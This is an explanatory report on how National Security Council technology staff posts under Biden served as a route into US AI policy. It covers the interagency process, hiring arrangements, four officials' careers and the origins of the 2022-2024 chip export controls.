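# National Security Council technology posts as a route into US AI policy

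## The National Security Council staff and its technology directorate

The National Security Council (NSC) staff consists of White House employees and officials on loan from other agencies, who coordinate security policy across the US government on the president's behalf. Under President Joe Biden, it included a Technology and National Security directorate, which worked on advanced chips, biotechnology, quantum computing and artificial intelligence. The directorate's staff could not sign regulations, but they could influence which questions reached senior officials, in what form and how soon. Such posts are therefore a possible route into AI policy.

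Much of US AI policy has concerned hardware. Companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run advanced models, and the government can restrict who buys them through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. No single department is responsible for the whole issue, so someone has to get the various officials to agree on one position. Commerce Department officials write the rules, the Pentagon worries about military use, diplomats have to deal with the allies whose firms make the chipmaking tools, and intelligence analysts know something about the buyers.

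### The council and its staff

In Washington, "the NSC" can mean either a council of cabinet members or the staff who prepare its meetings. The council came first, created by Congress in 1947. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, its members are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and, since an amendment of December 2022, the director of the White House pandemic office. The president may add others. The secretary of commerce, whose department runs the export controls on chips, is not a member by default.

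The NSC staff has clearly grown since its early years. In 1949 it had 31 people, including clerks, and about half of them were on loan from departments, according to the political scientist John Burke in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*. He also relays counts of 50 under George H.W. Bush, 100 under Bill Clinton, 200 under George W. Bush and about 400 under Barack Obama. Burke has little confidence in the exact numbers, because White House offices have a reason to undercount themselves and borrowed staff are easy to leave out. Part of the later growth came from a merger in 2009, when Obama folded the separate homeland security staff into the NSC's.

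Cabinet departments complained, and Robert Gates, Obama's first defense secretary, said the NSC staff's micromanagement "drove me crazy". Critics in Congress argued that a smaller staff would have to stick to strategy. A 2016 House bill would have capped the professional staff at 100, according to a background paper hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The law that passed that December set the cap at 200, and it took effect in June 2018.

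The cap covers professional staff whether the NSC employs them, borrows them from an agency or has them under contract, so a detailee (a federal employee lent by a home agency) uses up a place just as a political appointee does. People in mainly support or administrative jobs do not count. That exemption may explain why the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) gives a total of 300 to 400 people four years after the cap began. Or the total may be old, since the same sentence goes on to discuss cuts at the end of the Obama administration.

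### From director to coordinator

NSC staff titles mislead outsiders. A director manages few people, if any, and covers a set of issues, such as semiconductors, within a directorate headed by a senior director. The Biden-Harris Transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021), released on 8 January 2021, lists 21 members of the incoming staff, including 14 senior directors and no directors.

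A director spends most of the week on meetings and documents. The director calls meetings with agency counterparts, drafts the paper they will debate, and records what they agree. Agencies send draft speeches, testimony and rules that touch the subject, and the director clears them or returns them with changes. The director also writes memos and talking points for the national security advisor, who heads the whole staff. A deputy senior director edits and guides this work across several portfolios and stands in for the senior director when needed. The senior director chairs the more important meetings, sets priorities and does most of the briefing of superiors.

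Some administrations add coordinators above the senior directors. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, had three directorates under him. In a history of Biden's China policy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia report a colleague's view that Campbell let the senior directors do their own work and used his seniority to get items prioritised. One was an early meeting of the Quad (the United States, Australia, Japan and India), which he personally persuaded the president to make a priority. Chivvis and Hsia add that people were sometimes confused about where the post sat in the hierarchy.

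Access to the national security advisor matters at least as much as rank. Jake Sullivan, who held that job throughout Biden's term, told Jordan Schneider in *Jake Sullivan*, an interview for the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, that wars and other crises would have taken all his time if some of his staff had not kept "banging on my door" about slower-moving issues. His first example was chip controls. Sullivan was praising his own team, but his account is believable, because someone who covers one subject and works near the advisor can keep it on the agenda during a crisis.

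### How a proposal moves

Officials call the route from an idea to a presidential decision the interagency process. Its present form dates from 1989, when Brent Scowcroft, George H.W. Bush's national security advisor, set up three layers of committee beneath the president. Later presidents have kept the three layers but changed committee names. Biden's memorandum of February 2021 renamed "policy coordination committees" as "interagency policy committees" (Secrecy News, 2021). The lawyer John Bellinger (2021), in *National Security Memorandum 2*, found the overall structure similar to those of earlier presidents from both parties. In January 2025, a new memorandum overrode all previous guidance on the NSC's organisation and restored the name "policy coordination committees" (White House, 2025).

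To see how the layers work, suppose a US company designs a chip that falls just under the performance limit in the existing rules, and Chinese AI firms begin ordering it in bulk. A director in the Technology directorate thinks each sale should need a licence.

The director begins with a subgroup of working-level staff from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the intelligence agencies. The director has the most control at this stage, choosing the date, the attendees and, most importantly, the question. Asking "What do we do about this chip before the next shipment?" gives the group a deadline, whereas a technical discussion of "Should the limit come down?" could last all year.

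The proposal then goes to the interagency policy committee, which the senior director chairs and whose members hold about the rank of assistant secretary. In the invented case, the Pentagon's official wants a flat ban. The State Department's official expects an ally's firms to take over the lost sales, and the Commerce official doubts that customs officers can tell the chip from a closely related legal one. The director, who wrote the paper under discussion, can now revise the proposal, perhaps to require a licence only for large orders. If everyone can accept that, the argument may end here and Commerce can start drafting.

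If lower-level officials cannot settle a dispute, it goes to the Deputies Committee, where a deputy national security advisor chairs a meeting of the departments' second-ranking officials. A good paper at this stage sets out two or three options and who backs each. The next level is the Principals Committee, which consists of cabinet secretaries and is chaired by the national security advisor. Its members settle what they can and send the president a recommendation or a clear statement of their disagreement. The president then decides, sometimes in a full council meeting and sometimes by marking a memo.

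The chair matters quite a lot, judging by people who have sat in these meetings. In Scowcroft's day departments chaired the lowest committees. Richard Haass, then on the NSC staff, thought this a real weakness, because an assistant secretary of state had to referee the meeting and also argue State's case. By Biden's time NSC staff chaired these committees, which removes that conflict but gives the White House more control of the agenda. Burke recalls that before each meeting of the Deputies Committee, the next level up, Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, would ask him, "Where do you think we want to end up?" Everyone then had their say, and the meeting ended with a decision or a clearly defined disagreement. Gates also made the lower committees do the early sorting, much of which falls to a director, so that the issues were clear by the time deputies saw them.

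Limiting who attends a meeting is another way to influence a decision. For sensitive matters, the White House may replace a full committee with a "small group", according to Preston Marquis's Belfer Center explainer, *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*. In the hypothetical case, a deputies' small group would move faster and leak less, but it might leave out the department with the best objection.

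Stalling the chip proposal takes less skill. A director who dislikes it can request another intelligence assessment, sit on a draft, or put off scheduling a meeting. These tactics have limits, because a cabinet secretary who cares enough will call the national security advisor. A director who supports the proposal is limited too, since working-level enthusiasm achieves little if no deputy will spend twenty minutes on the subject.

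### Who holds the legal power

Even if the president sides with the director, the chip stays on sale until an agency with legal authority writes a rule. For civilian goods with military uses, that agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its staff draft the technical definitions, decide on licence applications and pursue violators. Under its statute, the council advises, assesses and recommends. Its fourth listed function, added in 2018, is to coordinate the response to foreign influence operations, which Congress specified it does "without assuming operational authority".

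BIS was an obscure agency until the chip controls of October 2022 made it one of the chief regulators of the chip designer Nvidia, according to the introduction to The Wire China's interview with the bureau's former head, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. These Commerce rules blocked China's direct purchases of the most advanced US chips, design software and chipmaking equipment. They also covered foreign manufacturers that rely on US technology, and all high-end chips made anywhere have some connection to US technology, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*.

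Commerce can apply the same power to AI models without publishing a rule. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that a particular export is now controlled. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official, said on ChinaTalk that the letter in some way regulated the export of an Anthropic model or foreigners' access to it, though parts of the letter remained private. White House staff may have played a part in the decision, but the letter had to come from Commerce.

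When a director on the staff asks BIS for a draft by Friday, BIS officials take the request seriously because they believe that the national security advisor, and ultimately the president, wants it. If they stop believing that, the director can do little more than call them and schedule meetings. A team of this size also relies on the agencies for most of its technical knowledge.

### A new directorate in 2021

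Sullivan told Schneider that his team created the Technology directorate "from whole cloth", and it existed almost from the start of the administration. The transition team named Tarun Chhabra, then a researcher at Georgetown University, as senior director for technology and national security on 8 January 2021, twelve days before the inauguration. On 2 February, Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021) quoted NSC spokesperson Emily Horne listing the technology and national security directorate, led by Chhabra, among those working on China. The White House could move this fast partly because NSC staff posts do not need Senate confirmation.

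"Whole cloth" is a slight exaggeration, because the NSC staff had handled export controls before. Burke's lists of NSC units include one for "Nonproliferation and Export Controls" in 1996, under Clinton, a name that tied export controls to the spread of weapons. The new directorate had a wider purpose, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace history describes as coordinating policy on technology competition between the United States and China. Sullivan's list of its subjects includes semiconductor export controls, biotechnology, quantum technology and the clean energy transition. AI entered this portfolio through competition with China and the chips central to that competition, which probably favoured people who knew about supply chains over people who knew about, say, consumer protection.

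In July 2021, fifteen months before the chip rules, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's technology summit that the administration had to make sure its export controls and investment screening suited "intense technology competition" (Sullivan, 2021). He was also looking at American investment going to competitors.

Several other White House offices had similar names or overlapping work. The closest in name was Anne Neuberger's. A second Biden-Harris Transition announcement, on 13 January 2021, named Neuberger, previously director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, as the first deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology. That post was also on the NSC staff and ranked above a senior director. The Carnegie Endowment's chart of the staff shows Neuberger's post, the Technology directorate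 and a technology and national security coordinator separately, although the title of Neuberger's post suggests that it included AI.

The Office of the National Cyber Director is separate from the NSC staff. Its first director, Chris Inglis, took the oath on 12 July 2021. The president may invite the national cyber director to council meetings. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office, is also separate from the NSC staff, but members of the NSC's Technology directorate held positions in both.

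The International Economics directorate, which the NSC shared with the National Economic Council (the White House's economic policy team), kept responsibility for sanctions and the screening of foreign investment in US companies. A proposal to stop a chip sale would therefore start with Chhabra's staff, while one to stop a Chinese firm from buying the chip's designer would start with the International Economics staff.

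## How four people got their posts

People join the NSC staff as political appointees, on detail from a federal agency, or on assignment from a university or nonprofit. The arrangement affects who pays them, how long they can stay and whether they have a job to go back to. Outsiders cannot tell from a title which arrangement someone has. For example, Tarun Chhabra came from Georgetown University and Steve Kelly came from the FBI, but both had the title "special assistant to the president and senior director".

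### Appointments, details and assignments

A political appointee works for the White House itself. Under the U.S. Code, the staff's executive secretary, a civilian appointed by the president, hires people and sets their pay at the president's direction. In practice, an incoming president's team picks many of the senior people, as Biden's transition team did with Chhabra. None of them needs Senate confirmation. By comparison, the think tank CSIS counted six Senate-confirmed posts at the Office of Management and Budget, an office of about the same size, in *Limiting Size of NSC Staff* (2016). Most White House appointments last no longer than the administration, and often end much sooner, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Appointees are not guaranteed another job afterward.

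The NSC has money for few employees of its own. In its *Congressional Budget Submission Fiscal Year 2025*, the Executive Office of the President requested $17.9 million for the NSC, enough for 67 full-time posts. In 2023 the NSC's payroll covered 58, at an average salary of about $150,000. The law allows 200 professional staff, so if the NSC was near that limit, most of its policy team must have been on other payrolls.

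NSC staff mostly come on detail, meaning on loan from another federal agency. According to the Belfer Center, junior staff are predominantly career officials on loan, while senior staff tend to be appointees, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the ratio has changed with each administration. Only current federal employees can go on detail. Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy put that condition in capital letters when it advertised for a *Deputy Executive Director of the National Science and Technology Council*, and warned that it would not consider anyone else. The home agency usually has to agree as well. ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, required an agency's endorsement for one of its own economic security posts. Neither job was on the NSC staff, but the NSC borrows from the same pool of federal employees.

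A detailee remains an employee of the home agency, which continues to pay their salary, although some borrowing offices reimburse it. The official returns to the agency when the detail ends, which can happen early. Detailees can also be sidelined before the detail formally ends. In January 2025 the new administration told about 160 of them to work from home while it reviewed staffing, as the Associated Press reported in *White House sidelines 160 National Security Council detailees as it reviews staffing*.

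The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also offers a route for people outside the federal government, by allowing universities, eligible nonprofits, and state and local governments to lend staff to federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets out the rules in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Managers at the agency and the lending institution are supposed to start the arrangement for their own organisations' benefit, and OPM considers it contrary to the program's spirit to arrange one around an employee's personal interests. The employee must agree to go, and must already have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position. Graduate research and teaching assistants are not eligible.

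The two organisations negotiate how to split the cost. The agency may pay all, some or none, and OPM advises that the side that benefits more should generally pay more. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by another two. The agreement should promise the person their old job back, or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. Either organisation can end the assignment at any time, preferably with 30 days' notice, and it must end immediately if the person leaves the lending organisation. Assignees may lead projects but may not rate or discipline federal employees, a restriction that would matter more to a senior director than to a director.

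OPM also tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent appointments, because the program is not meant for changing careers. Officially, then, it is the wrong program for a researcher who wants to leave academia permanently.

Most White House jobs require a security clearance, however a person is hired. According to 80,000 Hours, only US citizens can get one, getting one can take from months to more than a year, and past illegal drug use or worrying foreign ties can make it harder. People who already hold a clearance have an advantage when they apply for other jobs that require one, which probably favours officials from the State Department, the Pentagon or the FBI over academics.

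### Four careers

Chhabra had already worked on the NSC staff when Biden's team picked him. A lawyer with degrees from Stanford, Oxford and Harvard, he wrote speeches for the secretary of defense from 2013 to 2015. He then spent two years on Obama's NSC staff as a director for strategic planning and for human rights. He ran a project on international order at the Brookings Institution from 2017 to 2019 and was a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) from 2019 to 2021, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*.

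Judging by their titles, none of his jobs before 2019 was mainly about technology. But a report he coauthored in February 2020 recommended that the United States and its key allies coordinate their terms for exporting leading AI chips to China, according to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. Eleven months later the transition team named him senior director. He later became coordinator for technology and national security, and rose from special assistant to deputy assistant to the president. A former official told the newsletter Statecraft that deputy assistant is the middle of three White House ranks.

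Chhabra's earlier time on the NSC staff may have helped him as much as his two years at CSET. His CSET colleague Ben Buchanan, who also joined the Biden White House, had imagined that someone, perhaps the president, simply made a decision and it was carried out. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled a colleague telling him in a meeting, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice."

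Chris McGuire was a career official whose original subject was nuclear weapons. After working at the consultancy McKinsey and taking a master's degree in public policy at Harvard, he became the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control. He also worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer. He moved into AI through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, where he was director for research and analysis. He was the Technology directorate's deputy senior director from 2022 to 2024, according to his Council on Foreign Relations profile, *Chris McGuire*. Buchanan remembers him arriving at the White House with the 2021 group, possibly because McGuire was at one point a senior advisor in the White House science office.

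McGuire then returned to the State Department for the first months of Trump's second term, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He stayed until the summer of 2025, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that October, and then joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as a senior fellow. His return to State is consistent with having been on detail to the NSC, but his published biographies do not give the terms of his work there.

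Saif Khan had the most technical background of the four. He has two physics degrees from Wayne State University and a law degree from Ohio State, and worked as an intellectual property lawyer for technology companies, including Hewlett-Packard. At CSET he studied the chip supply chain. In a paper he coauthored in April 2020, Khan argued for controls on chipmaking equipment that would keep China "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips", according to WIRED. He then became a director in the Technology directorate, covering semiconductors, AI and quantum technology.

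While Khan held that post, the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) listed him as a visiting professor of the practice. That is consistent with an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but ARLIS does not call it one, and the White House may have employed him directly. Khan has also advised the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party and coordinated AI policy as counselor to the secretary of commerce, according to *Saif Khan*, his profile at the Institute for Progress (IFP). He is now a fellow at IFP, a think tank focused on innovation. In late 2025 it published his work on whether the United States should sell certain Nvidia chips to China.

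Garrett Berntsen took a much more ordinary path. He had been an Army logistics officer, a country director on the Pentagon's Afghanistan desk and a senior manager at the consultancy Deloitte before he became the State Department's deputy chief data officer in September 2020. Grace Dille of the trade publication MeriTalk wrote that the NSC took him on detail from State as a director for technology and national security. He started in June 2023 and was back at State by May 2024 as deputy chief data and AI officer (Cooper, 2024, *State Department Appoints Garrett Berntsen as Deputy Chief Data & AI Officer*). He described the new job as the same team with "a slightly updated title".

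Detailees can also hold higher posts. Steve Kelly was an FBI supervisory special agent and the bureau's chief of cyber policy when he became the NSC's senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology, in a different directorate from Chhabra. He held that post on detail, according to his U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaker biography. Like Chhabra, he had worked on the NSC staff under Obama.

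| | Prior expertise | Earlier ties to colleagues | Form of employment | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra | Defense speechwriting, strategic planning, technology research | CSET; Obama's NSC staff | Probably political appointee | Anthropic |
| McGuire | Nuclear arms control, AI commission research | AI commission | Not public | State Department, then Council on Foreign Relations |
| Khan | Physics, technology law, chip supply chains | CSET | Not public; also a visiting professor | House China committee and Commerce Department, then Institute for Progress |
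| Berntsen | Government data, Army logistics | None known | Detail from State | State Department |

All four people got posts, so their careers can't be used to estimate how many people tried. Other researchers may have written equally good papers on chips in 2020 and heard nothing from the transition team, and other State Department officials may have asked for a detail and been refused because their managers could not spare them. Nobody has published a count of either group.

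### The CSET network and the move to industry

CSET opened in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which was concerned about the risk from advanced AI, among other things. The funder is aligned with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Within about two years, four people who had overlapped at CSET were heading to the Biden White House to work on AI policy: Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan and Jason Matheny, the center's founding director.

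These appointments are easy to object to because a single donor paid for a research center whose staff then brought similar ideas about Chinese access to computing power into a small White House team. People who thought the risk overstated, or the cost to US companies too high, had no comparable group in the White House. 80,000 Hours describes the pattern as normal for Washington, where new administrations recruit from think tanks that share their outlook and junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into government. That makes the pattern less suspicious, but it can still narrow the range of advice a president gets.

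The AI commission was only partly independent of CSET. McGuire came through the commission rather than CSET, and the commission, like CSET's researchers, recommended coordinated controls on chipmaking equipment. But Matheny belonged to both groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no members in common.

The main defence, which comes from Buchanan, is that hardly anyone else was available. He told ChinaTalk that the small group arrived with convictions about computing power "at a time when not many people cared about AI". Buchanan belonged to the group and is proud of its work, so he is not a neutral witness, but the dates support him. Chhabra and Khan published their recommendations in the first half of 2020, and Buchanan published an article on computing power that summer, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. An administration that wanted people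 who had already thought hard about AI chips would have had few to choose from.

But the list was short partly because few funders had paid anyone to study the subject. Open Philanthropy's money helped create the expertise, so it also helped determine who had it. That seems a good reason for other funders to support people with different views, but not for the White House to have hired people who knew less. Not everyone came from this circle, since Berntsen and Kelly have no visible connection to CSET or the commission.

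Another complaint concerns where officials go after leaving government. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic and is a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution*. He has prepared Senate testimony for the company on AI chips, a subject he handled in government. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* quotes him as writing in that testimony that the Biden administration "did not take action that was decisive or rapid enough". Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and plausibly gains when they have fewer chips. A sceptic could reasonably worry that officials who want such jobs will be lenient with future employers, or that companies hire former officials for access to their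 old colleagues.

Chhabra was recommending coordinated chip exports before Anthropic existed, which weakens the suspicion about his motive but doesn't address the worry about access. But he was the only one of the four who went to an AI company. Khan and McGuire ended up at think tanks that work on the same questions, and Berntsen returned to his old department.

Federal conflict-of-interest law covers some of this. It bars officials from taking part in matters in which they, their immediate family or an organisation connected to them have a financial interest. According to OPM, the same rule applies to people on assignment from universities and nonprofits, as do bans on disclosing confidential information and on acting as an agent for others in government matters. None of the rules OPM lists prevents someone from later taking a job at an AI company, although other federal law restricts how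 former officials may lobby the government. The financial-interest rules also don't cover the complaint about CSET, because sharing a view with a former employer's donor is not a financial interest.

### Credentials, timing and party ties

80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, advises people not to expect a White House job early on. Most staff arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank. Elite degrees help, but how much depends on the president. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had an Ivy League degree, compared with 21% in Trump's first term. Chhabra and McGuire both have Harvard degrees. 80,000 Hours also says that proven expertise or a strong network can make up for a less prestigious degree. Khan, whose degrees are from public universities in Michigan and Ohio, seems to be an example.

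The guide cautions that a doctorate can take more than six years and usually helps little outside academia and a few technical fields. For people who think the important AI decisions will come within three to five years, it suggests a shorter master's degree, a policy fellowship or a job in Congress, where a bachelor's degree is often enough.

Policy knowledge may count for less in the White House as a whole than applicants expect. *Presidential Capacity* (Lowande and Birdsong, 2024) used records of staff across the White House from 1995 to 2024 and found that presidents tend to hire people with media and public relations experience over policy experts. The Technology directorate's hiring looks rather different, although Chhabra started out as a speechwriter.

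The advice on timing is to build expertise and contacts before an issue becomes urgent, as Khan and Chhabra did with chips. Copying them is harder now that AI is front-page news, and a newcomer may do better with a narrower subject that few people in Washington have mastered. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, arguing that the field still has too few people who understand both the technology and the policy.

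Party ties matter most for appointees. Interning for a member of Congress or donating to a candidate can help someone's chances with one party and hurt them with the other. Chhabra worked in the White House under Obama and Biden, and spent most of Trump's first term at think tanks. McGuire, a civil servant, worked for the government under three presidents and four administrations. Career staff can stay on in this way, but they must carry out the policies of whoever wins.

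The workload is heavy in any of these posts. Dean Ball, who worked on AI in Trump's science office until August 2025, compares the White House complex to a solar system in which the heat and gravity increase towards the president. In Hyperdimensional's *What It's Like to Work at the White House*, he writes that the pace of a day can "change at a moment's notice" when something gets the president's attention. NSC staff are also known for working long hours. In ChinaTalk's *Is the NSC Unwell?*, the historian John Gans discusses how the NSC's design puts crushing burdens on its mid-level and senior staff. Jordan Schneider, introducing the interview, mentions that Jake Sullivan was still working at four in the morning when someone tried to break into his home.

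## The directorate's influence under Biden: chip controls and the AI memorandum

The Technology directorate's best-known work is the set of chip controls that the Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022. WIRED's August 2025 article, the fullest account of their origins, starts with two papers that Chhabra and Khan coauthored in 2020, one on AI chips and the other on chipmaking machines. Limits on only one of these would be weak, because China could still buy either the chips or the machines to make them.

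### From the papers to the rule

According to WIRED, work on the plan began during the presidential transition. To turn it into law, the group needed the head of BIS, and Alan Estevez did not start in that job until April 2022. He was outside their circle and had spent 36 years at the Defense Department. At a January 2025 CSIS event, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, he recalled that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo recruited him on a video call and refused to end it until he said yes. Chhabra and Jason Matheny described their plan to Estevez at a breakfast in 2022, and the rule took about six more months.

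Estevez described the rule's origins differently when he spoke at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, three weeks after the announcement. In the transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he calls the rule "business as usual" for BIS and part of a review of China policy that he had announced to Congress in July. The two accounts are compatible, since an agency head will naturally present a rule as the agency's own work even if White House staff suggested it.

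Sullivan announced the change of policy before the rule came out, in a speech at a technology summit on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, 2022). He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also pointed to the controls that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year, which he thought showed that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as keep technology out of its hands.

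Under a sliding scale, the best chip that China may buy improves whenever American chips do, while under a fixed limit it stays the same as the newest chips move further ahead. When Paul Scharre of CNAS asked Estevez which kind the October rule was, Estevez said he expected to stay on the same "floor". Chhabra has since defended the change on historical grounds, saying in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that CoCom, the Western export control group of the Cold War, never aimed to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. He says that idea caught on only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no comparable rival.

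The speech also mattered inside the government. When Estevez was asked how he had balanced security against trade, he told the CNAS audience that the national security advisor had been talking publicly about export controls, so BIS had "guidance from the top".

### What the rule restricted

The rule covered advanced chips made abroad with US technology as well as American ones, so a Chinese company could no longer design such a chip and have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make it.

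The rule restricted chipmaking tools by generation, covering those used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a newer generation) and the more advanced kinds of memory. It also restricted the components Chinese firms would need to copy those tools, and barred Americans from helping to run the restricted production lines. Commerce would generally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories but consider allied companies' factories in China case by case. Older chips, at 28 nanometres and above, stayed legal; Estevez gave the example of chips in washing machines.

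Estevez's public case for the rule in 2022 was mostly about weapons, including better radar, sensors and guided munitions. He mentioned AI but not language models, and ChatGPT came out the following month. Chhabra says language models were "a big focus" when the controls were introduced. He told ChinaTalk that officials talked about nuclear modelling and weapons design because people found those easier to understand, although such uses need too few chips for export controls to affect them much. His account fits WIRED's, in which the plan began with people who had been writing about AI chips since 2020.

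### The allies

The United States acted first and alone. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), a commentary in War on the Rocks, called this a "risky gamble" because other countries' companies could replace the American tools that China had lost. Estevez answered that about 11 of the controlled tools were made only in the United States, so Dutch or Japanese firms would need some time to develop substitutes. He said allies had also asked whether Washington would accept some of the cost itself, and he called the rule a "down payment".

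The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in January 2023, the month both prime ministers met Biden. The Dutch restrictions followed in March and covered advanced machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for equipment that prints circuits onto chips. A CNAS (2023) commentary from October described the Dutch and Japanese controls as very narrow and aimed at particular items, while American exporters faced broader restrictions on whole factories. Estevez disagrees, and told The Wire China in June 2026 that the negotiations had got "close to parity".

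This diplomacy is some of the better evidence that White House staff mattered. A decision to give up sales to China involves an allied country's trade ministry, its defence and intelligence agencies and its diplomats. Chhabra found that these bodies often could not settle it unless the leader's office took part. That office expects to deal with the White House, and BIS officials could explain what a tool did but could not speak for the president. Estevez gave a similar description in October 2022, with the national security advisor, the commerce secretary and NSC staff all calling allies.

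### Two rounds of tightening

The first rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its best products and sold the results to China legally as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s. "We didn't get the parameter exactly right," Estevez said at CSIS, adding that almost nobody on his team had ever made a semiconductor. He learned what to measure by talking to people who had, including staff at a new Commerce office that subsidized chip factories, and to chip designers and AI companies.

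In October 2023 Commerce dropped the connection-speed test and extended the controls to chips with a processing score as low as 1,600, down from 4,800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, explains that a buyer with enough weaker chips can still train a large model. Commerce also began to measure computing power per unit of chip area, so that companies could not avoid the limit by making a chip smaller. It extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries to stop resale to China. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that Raimondo promised revisions "at least annually".

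The next big revision came nearly fourteen months later, on 2 December 2024. By then the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone, using older machines that print a fine pattern in several passes. This method wastes a lot of chips, but a subsidised company can absorb the loss. The new rule therefore restricted the tools that make the technique possible, including foreign-made ones. It also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, and added 140 companies to the Entity List, which meant they needed a licence to buy American technology. One new warning to exporters concerned an SMIC site where an overhead track carried wafers between a restricted factory and an unrestricted one, in effect making them a single factory.

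Critics doubt that the controls can keep working. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, finds that such controls grow over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts partners to defect, and that the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway. Others argue that the controls cost American firms revenue they would have spent on research, and push China to build its own industry sooner. Even Raimondo, whose department issued the rules, called them "speed bumps" in 2024 and said that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand". Estevez replies that she was arguing for more investment at home and that nobody fought harder for BIS's budget. He accepts that the controls only delay China. China set out to replace foreign chips in its 2015 industrial plan, he says, years before the controls, and DeepSeek's chief executive has named the chip shortage as the company's main problem. Chhabra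 adds that China's progress should be compared with what it would have achieved if it had been free to buy the chips.

### Where the White House and Commerce disagreed

WIRED reports that the White House and Commerce argued over whether the list of controlled items should be broad or narrow. Their drafts are not public, so the published rule is the best guide to the compromise. It covers a narrow range of products, leaving out the older chips that make up much of the trade, but its methods are broad and extend to foreign factories, spare parts and the work of individual Americans. This could partly satisfy both people who wanted a short list and people who wanted a rule that was hard to evade.

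Commerce also acted less like a trade department in this dispute than its name suggests. Estevez told the CNAS audience that he did not consult his counterpart on the trade side of the department before acting, and that nobody had asked him to weigh security against trade. Raimondo had hired him partly because he thought like a defence official. He did give some consideration to business. He told The Wire China that before each major control, officials went through a checklist: what they wanted to achieve, whether the control would achieve it, whether they could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies, and how the other side might retaliate.

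Later cases suggest that each side won some arguments. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which limited chip exports to many countries besides China. Estevez thought its method was sound but "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors", so he evidently issued a rule with parts he would have left out. He has not said who insisted on them. He kept to his own view on whether to extend the Entity List automatically to companies majority-owned by a listed firm. He considered doing so, but decided that BIS should pick the subsidiaries itself because some were harmless and useful to American suppliers.

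Chhabra appears to have lost some arguments too. When Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk said to him that the controls had come out slowly, Chhabra called the process a "give-and-take" between industry and security interests, and said that of course the person in his job would have liked to do more, and faster. His answer suggests that the directorate could not dictate to Commerce.

### How much was the directorate's doing

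Former officials told WIRED that the controls happened in large part because Chhabra was skilled at working the bureaucracy. But most of the people who can describe how the rule was made took part in making it. Chhabra, Estevez and Sullivan are all defending their own records, and Chhabra now works for a company that favours strict controls, so their accounts are most convincing when they credit someone else.

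Sullivan, Estevez and Chhabra all give some of the credit to the first Trump administration. That administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE, Huawei and SMIC, as the legal publication Lawfare noted when the October rule came out. It also got the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Sullivan told The Wire China in March 2026 that the Trump team had "pioneered" this kind of restriction. Estevez sees "continuity of action" between the two administrations, and Chhabra says he inherited work by Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security advisor. This weakens the directorate's claim to originality but not the case for NSC posts in general, because Pottinger and his team were also on the NSC staff.

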